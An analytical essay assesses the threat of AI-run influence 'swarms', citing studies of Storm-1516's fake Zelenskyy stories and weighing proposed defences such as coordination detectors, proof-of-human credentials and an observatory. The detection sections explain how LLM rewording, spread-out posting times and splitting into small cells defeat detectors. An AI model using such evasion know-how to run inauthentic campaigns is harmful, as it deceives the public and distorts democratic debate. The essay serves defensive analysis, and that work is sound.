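A Clemson University study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* is a useful test of both sides because it measures reach without assuming that reach changes anyone's mind. It covers Storm-1516, the Russia-linked group behind the fake video about James Talarico. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with two of the researchers, Linvill and Patrick Warren.

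The team followed 11 false stories, spread between 2023 and 2025, about luxuries that Ukraine's President Volodymyr Zelenskyy or his wife had supposedly bought. The luxuries included a villa in Egypt, a Bugatti and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. These details made the stories easy to track. Hardly anyone had mentioned Cartier and Zelenskyy together before, and it is difficult to discuss the jewellery story without using the word "Cartier". The researchers measured the share of X posts mentioning Zelenskyy that also contained a story's keyword, before and after the story's release. For the story about a yacht, the share beforehand was essentially zero.

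In the week after release, an average of about 8% of all conversation about Zelenskyy on X concerned the new story about an invented purchase.

The 8% figure applies only to one week on one platform. It comes from a keyword count, which includes people who mock or rebut a story as well as those who believe it, although the team also read a large sample of full posts as a check. The researchers chose well-documented stories, which may have spread further than the group's typical efforts.

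Even so, the study exposes a gap in Simon and Altay's argument. An experiment that looked only for changed votes could find no effect even if a foreign operation was supplying a noticeable share of the debate. Linvill believes Storm-1516 mainly aims to change what people talk about. Policymakers may then mistake this talk for public opinion, which is close to what Schroeder and colleagues fear from synthetic consensus.

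The study does not clearly support the swarm paper either. Storm-1516 made up a story and placed it online. Finding an audience was a real problem, which the group solved by using human influencers with existing followers to carry the story into communities that wanted to believe it. Ordinary users then repeated it without knowing where it came from. A swarm would add much to the danger only if it cost less than those influencers or reached people they cannot, and nobody has made that comparison.

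### The 2026 midterms and the 2028 forecast

In January 2026, Kunst predicted that swarms would have little effect on that year's US midterm elections but would probably be in use by the 2028 presidential election. The prediction about the midterms seems to have held up.

Jared Holt and his colleagues at Open Measures, which tracks harmful online content, monitored social media in the weeks around the vote. In *After the Vote*, Holt reports many rumours about fraud. On election day, thousands of accounts boosted reports of power cuts and faulty machines and speculated that the problems were deliberate. The rumours declined after President Trump told *The New York Times* that he was willing to accept the results, and they did not lead to disruption offline.

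This fits Simon and Altay's view that politicians matter more than technology, but not perfectly, because posts Trump later shared casting doubt on the voting machines did not catch on widely. Counting the accounts that boosted a rumour also cannot show whether people or software ran them, so the monitoring is stronger evidence that there was no disruption than that there were no swarms.

Kunst's correct forecast for 2026 is also weak evidence for the swarm paper, because anyone who thought swarms were a fantasy would have forecast the same thing. The two sides' forecasts differ for 2028, but Kunst predicted only that somebody would use swarms, which an operator could do without changing any votes.

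### How much does it mean that nobody has found one?

A skilful swarm would be hard to see, so investigators may catch only the clumsy operations, like the 2023 botnet whose accounts posted chatbots' refusal messages. A lack of known cases therefore proves little, and it is not a sign of how good the swarms are.

Suppose that you put the probability that a swarm is operating at *p*, and that investigators would have found it by now with probability *d*. If they have found nothing, and would not mistake something else for a swarm, the probability falls to

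*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 30% before investigators look for a swarm. If they would catch one 80% of the time, finding none lowers the probability to about 8%. If they would catch one only 20% of the time, it falls to about 26%, and if they had no chance of catching one, it stays at 30%. Poor detection makes the lack of evidence less reassuring, but the lack of evidence never raises the probability of a threat.

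Much depends on *d*, which has probably fallen in one important respect. Platforms used to give outside researchers data on many of the networks they removed, and DiResta says that her Stanford team published more than 70 analyses between 2019 and 2024. Only the platforms could see login patterns, device information and IP addresses, which help to show where a user connects from, but they could not follow an operation onto other platforms as outsiders could. Outside researchers now have less data. Warren and Linvill relied mainly on counts of posts about Zelenskyy, and Linvill had to start his check of X's Chinese accounts from a hashtag in a screenshot.

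Schroeder and colleagues explain that LLMs perform worse in many African languages because of a shortage of data, which makes fully automated campaigns harder to run in those languages. The shortage also weakens moderation and fact-checking tools, so a crude campaign might survive longer than it would in English.

But an operation leaves traces besides its posts. A criminal investigation exposed the 968-account bot farm, and a leak revealed GoLaxy's plans. An operator can vary the wording of every post and still have employees who talk or servers that police can seize. OpenAI found the Russian and Iranian operators through their use of ChatGPT. A swarm that ran on downloaded models would leave no record with an AI company, though somebody would still have to set it up, supply the accounts and pay for it.

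## Which defences does the paper propose, and could they work?

Schroeder and colleagues want to make manipulation more expensive and easier to discover, so that fewer operators consider it worthwhile, though they do not expect any measure to stop every swarm. In their October 2026 study, they add that ordinary civic communication should become safer and easier at the same time.

Most of the measures concern who is behind a message and whether its senders are secretly working together, so nobody has to judge whether the message is true. This suits the threat, because the 400 invented supporters of a new road in the earlier example could say only true things about the road. It also leaves gaps, such as the false video about James Talarico. The video started on one account, so a search for coordinated accounts would probably not have kept it out of Google's answers.

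### How detectors look for coordination

The paper's first proposed defence is software that continuously scans a platform for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) sets out the general method, and Menczer worked on both papers.

An investigator first guesses which traces an operator would find hard to hide, such as shared images, links or posting times. The investigator then records which accounts left which traces and connects any two accounts that have many in common. Rare traces can count for more, because thousands of strangers may share a popular photo. Finally, the investigator discards the weak connections (in three of the five case studies, all but the top 0.5% or 1%) and inspects the groups that remain.

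In one case study, the team searched tweets from around the 2018 US midterms for accounts that had used the same five or more hashtags in the same order on the same day. To see why such a match is suspicious, suppose everyone picks five different hashtags at random from the same 20. There are 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 = 1,860,480 possible sequences, so two independent accounts have about one chance in 1.9 million of matching. But there are about 50 million pairs among 10,000 accounts, so around 27 would match by luck. One matching pair therefore proves little, but a matching group of several hundred accounts could hardly arise by luck.

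Pacheco and colleagues found 1,809 accounts that matched in this way. The largest group on the day they illustrate had 404 accounts, which had all called for stricter gun laws through an app named Backfire Trump. Researchers can't tell from this method whether the accounts were fake or belonged to people who cared about gun control, because it detects coordination but not who is behind it or what they intend. Pacheco and colleagues warn that social movements coordinate their hashtags too.

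### What happens when an LLM rewords the posts

The team already expected operators to paraphrase their messages with GPT-2, an early LLM, but thought the hashtags would stay the same. An operator with a current LLM can easily vary the hashtags too. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites studies in which coordinated accounts changed their posting intervals and imitated the language of genuine communities.

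Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested how much this matters. They hid invented campaigns, each with 5 to 20 fake channels, among real messages from up to 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. An LLM wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each fake channel and added the campaign's message one or four times. Because the researchers had planted the fakes, they knew which channels were fake, which investigators on a real platform almost never do.

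Each score below is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen fake channel as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

| What the detector compares | Easy campaign | Harder campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | Copied posts: 1 | Reworded posts: 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting times | Within five minutes: 0.95–0.97 | Spread over six hours: 0.42–0.54 |
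| Links | Same link: 1 | No link: no better than guessing |
| Meaning | Four campaign posts a day: 1 | One vague campaign post a day: 0.87–0.94 |

An operator can defeat the first three detectors without giving anything up. The fourth is much better, and it worked even when half of the fake channels wrote in Russian and half in English. But it is of little practical use against the quiet campaigns, although its scores for them look respectable. Real channels far outnumbered fake ones, and of the ten channels that looked most suspicious, on average at most one was fake.

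Still, a campaign that makes its point once a day will need more time or more accounts to pass for public opinion, so detection can make an operator's work harder even if it catches no one. The test may also have been too easy, because the fake channels were new and did not adapt to the detectors.

Some groups are too small or too loosely coordinated for any detector. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, work out where the limits lie. They give every pair of accounts a score for how surprising their timing would be if they were independent. Independent pairs average zero. If a coordinated group of *k* accounts hides among *n* accounts in total, and pairs within the group have an average score of μ, one practical test finds the group when roughly

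μ > √*n* / (*k* − 1)

With 10,000 accounts in total, a group of 101 needs an average score above 1, and a group of 51 needs a score above 2. If the group of 101 scores below about 0.3, no test is reliable, however much computing power it uses. An operator could exploit these limits by splitting a swarm into small cells that have little to do with one another, though this would make it harder for the cells to support each other's posts.

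Iannucci and colleagues also tried their method on 26 known influence operations. Its best version agreed with the existing labels slightly better than earlier methods did, with a median score of 0.40 out of 1 against 0.39. But the method found unusually dense clusters in nearly all the data, even where the clusters consisted mostly of ordinary accounts. When the team pooled several kinds of behaviour, typically no more than 22% of the accounts the method picked out belonged to the operation. All 26 operations had already been caught, which may make them easier to find than undetected ones.

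### Why most flagged accounts could be genuine

Reported results are far better for detectors that judge one account at a time. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined profile details, behaviour and text, and correctly classified 98.46% and 97.50% of accounts in two data sets of people and LLM-driven bots. Several older detectors did no better than chance on the second set.

But about half of the accounts in those tests were bots. Nobody knows how many swarm accounts exist on real platforms, but their share is probably much smaller, so a flagged account would be more likely to belong to a real person than it was in the tests.

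If a platform had 1,000,000 accounts and 1% belonged to swarms, there would be 10,000 swarm accounts. A detector that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 2% of the other accounts would flag 9,500 swarm accounts and 19,800 genuine ones. Only about 32% of the flagged accounts would belong to swarms.

TRACE-Bot would face the same problem. Its published results imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.8% of the people in one data set and 4.5% in the other. If 1% of accounts were bots, about 36% of the accounts it flagged would be bots at the first error rate, and about 18% at the second.

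TRACE-Bot's results may overstate how well it detects bots. Profile details alone worked as well as the full detector on one data set and better on the other, so TRACE-Bot may partly have learned to recognise how researchers put the data together. In one set, the human accounts came from collections several years older than the bots. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends a harder test that compares bots with people who post just as often, and trains the detector on past elections before testing it on current debate.

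A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If another such detector with the same error rates examined the 29,300 flagged accounts, it would flag 9,025 swarm accounts and only 396 genuine ones, so 96% of the remaining flags would be right.

The assumption behind that figure fails for real grassroots campaigns. If 5,000 tenants paste a campaign's suggested wording into their posts on the same evening, a detector might flag 2,000 of them (40%) instead of 100 (2%). A second detector that looks at wording or timing would flag many of the same tenants. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) reports that researchers have had good results in finding coordination, but only limited success in telling authentic coordination from inauthentic.

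The mistakes can also fall on some political groups more than others. Antonakaki and Ioannidis set their meaning-based detector to catch 80% of the fake channels in one of the quiet campaigns. At that setting, it wrongly flagged 27% of the channels aligned with Iran, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the Israeli ones. Some groups had only a handful of channels, so the exact rates are uncertain. The detector tended to flag channels that relay the same sources, although news aggregators normally do this.

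To reduce the risk of misuse, Schroeder and colleagues propose in the preprint independent audits, public dashboards and a requirement that detection have an explicit democratic mandate. Audits would be most useful if they published how often accounts in each political community are wrongly flagged, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest. Audits still could not show who runs an account, so a flag is a good reason to investigate an account but not to suspend it.

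### Shields, simulations and defensive agents

Three of the other proposals rely on detection, and so they inherit its errors.

An "AI shield" would be optional software in a browser or operating system. It would label posts that probably came from a swarm, explain why and let the user hide them. To protect privacy, it would score posts on the user's own device. However, one person's feed contains only a small part of a coordinated campaign, so a shield would need the platform's risk signals to work well. With the detector in the example above, about two out of three labelled accounts would belong to real people, some of whom would then have to convince others that they are real.

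**Simulated swarms** are meant to test detectors before an election. Because defenders rarely see a real swarm's code, the preprint proposes filling an artificial copy of a platform with AI agents and letting hostile ones attack it. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a similar simulation of Telegram, with 100 ordinary channels run by an LLM. Every detector failed in it, including one that had easily found the same kind of campaign in real data. A campaign could not stand out because the simulated channels all wrote so much alike, with a typical similarity score about 40 times that of real channels.

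In the simulation, the detector flagged several ordinary channels as members of the campaign after they had picked up its claims and restated them. This is a useful warning that people persuaded by a swarm may look just like the swarm. Planting artificial campaigns in real data still seems a better way to test detectors than simulation, but it may become less reliable as more real people write with LLMs and begin to sound alike.

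Defensive agents would answer manipulation with accurate information and warn the communities it targets. Schroeder and colleagues cite research by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. However, defensive agents could themselves drown out human voices. The *Science* version sets strict conditions on their use. The preprint already required clear labels and human oversight, and allowed agents to step in only where somebody had detected manipulation.

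That last condition is the least likely to be met, because detectors are often wrong. If an official AI agent wrongly told 2,000 real tenants that their campaign was fake, it would help the campaign's opponents and teach the tenants to distrust official warnings.

The preprint also proposes that AI companies test how persuasive their models are, publish the scores before release and watermark what the models write. These steps would help with large commercial models but do little about small models that an operator can download and run at home.

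### Proving that an account is human

With proof-of-human credentials, a trusted issuer would check once that somebody is a real person and give them a digital credential. That person could then show a platform that they hold one without revealing their name. If each person could get only one, an operator with 1,000 personas would have to persuade, pay or steal from 1,000 people. This fits the aim of raising operators' costs better than any detector does, because it doesn't depend on spotting the swarm.

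Schroeder and colleagues concede in the preprint that such credentials are "no panacea". Millions of people have no formal identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Cyborg propaganda would also pass verification.

The danger to dissidents is harder to fix. In Egypt, opponents of the regime avoided repression by using accounts with no personal information and deleting posts calling for protests. A compulsory credential could expose them if the issuer kept records and the police demanded them. The October study therefore proposes that people post under verified pseudonyms, renew their verification from time to time and have strong legal protection against unmasking. This would work in a country with independent courts. Where the government controls both the courts and the issuer, a voluntary scheme is much safer, but it leaves operators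 free to use unverified accounts.

### Following the money and publishing the evidence

Fake engagement earns money for the people who sell it, and it can make a platform look busier to advertisers. In the preprint, Schroeder and colleagues called regulation of the sellers "a key priority", but gave it only one sentence. In the *Science* version, they put more weight on commercial measures, including cutting the revenue from fake engagement. In that version's abstract, they favour "pragmatic mechanisms over voluntary compliance", presumably because few companies would choose to give up revenue.

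Withholding advertising income from flagged activity is one of the more promising ideas. Regulators could tolerate more errors than they could with suspensions, because someone flagged by mistake would lose a little income but could still post. It would put more pressure on contractors and spammers than on intelligence services, which don't need their accounts to make a profit. But a state that rents accounts from a commercial seller would have to pay more if the seller's other customers disappeared.

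Of the proposed defences, the AI Influence Observatory changed most between the two versions. The May 2025 version proposed a UN-backed body that would combine warning signals from platforms and AI companies with reports from civil society. It would issue quick public warnings, rated by confidence and likely harm, and maintain a searchable database of confirmed cases. Delegates from UN member states would take turns on its board, alongside independent technologists and civil society groups.

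By January 2026 the observatory had become a distributed network for collecting and checking evidence. Under the first plan, governments that run influence operations could have helped decide what counted as one, and the change removes that problem. It also makes the network harder to capture or shut down. But members may disagree in public about a case, and a network without legal powers can't make a platform hand over data. Without better access to data than outside researchers have now, its members would struggle to confirm cases.

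### Would governments help?

The *Science* version gives more weight to the risk of government failure than the preprint did, and events in the United States have confirmed that risk. In October 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* reported that the second Trump administration had rolled back many of the protections against foreign influence that the previous three administrations had introduced. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, reported that the federal government was giving state and industry partners less help.

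Better detection is of limited use if warnings can't reach election officials. Intelligence officials were still following Russian, Chinese and Iranian efforts, but Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026) quotes CNN's finding, from interviews with nearly a dozen election security experts, that the channels for warning election officials were at their weakest since 2016.

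Leaders may also misuse the threat. In July, Trump warned in a televised address that US elections were vulnerable to foreign attack and accused China of trying to influence the 2020 vote. He offered no evidence that anyone had disrupted an election or miscounted ballots, and the Chinese actions he described involved legally acquiring voter rolls. By October, Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees had rehearsed what to do if he alleged foreign interference in the midterms, according to CBS News' *Top intel Democrats say they've "war-gamed" how to react*. An observatory that published its evidence could make such claims easier to check, but only for people who trusted it over the president.

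Some governments run the fake accounts themselves. Before Uganda's 2021 election, government-linked accounts took part in coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and when Facebook suspended them, the authorities blocked Facebook. Ethiopia's government has borrowed the language of fact-checking for its own messaging and organises a "media army" of supporters. A law requiring platforms to remove "coordinated" political accounts would give such governments another way to silence opponents, while their own paid supporters could truthfully say they were real people.

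Platforms are not a dependable substitute. Schroeder and colleagues point out in the October study that platforms already hold much of the data needed to find coordination, but have rarely made African countries a priority. The team wants platforms to open this data to independent researchers and accept outside audits. It also wants regional bodies such as the African Union, which already coordinates election observation, to monitor AI-run campaigns jointly. Joint monitoring would make it harder for one government to suppress a case, though some of the African Union's member governments have something to hide themselves.
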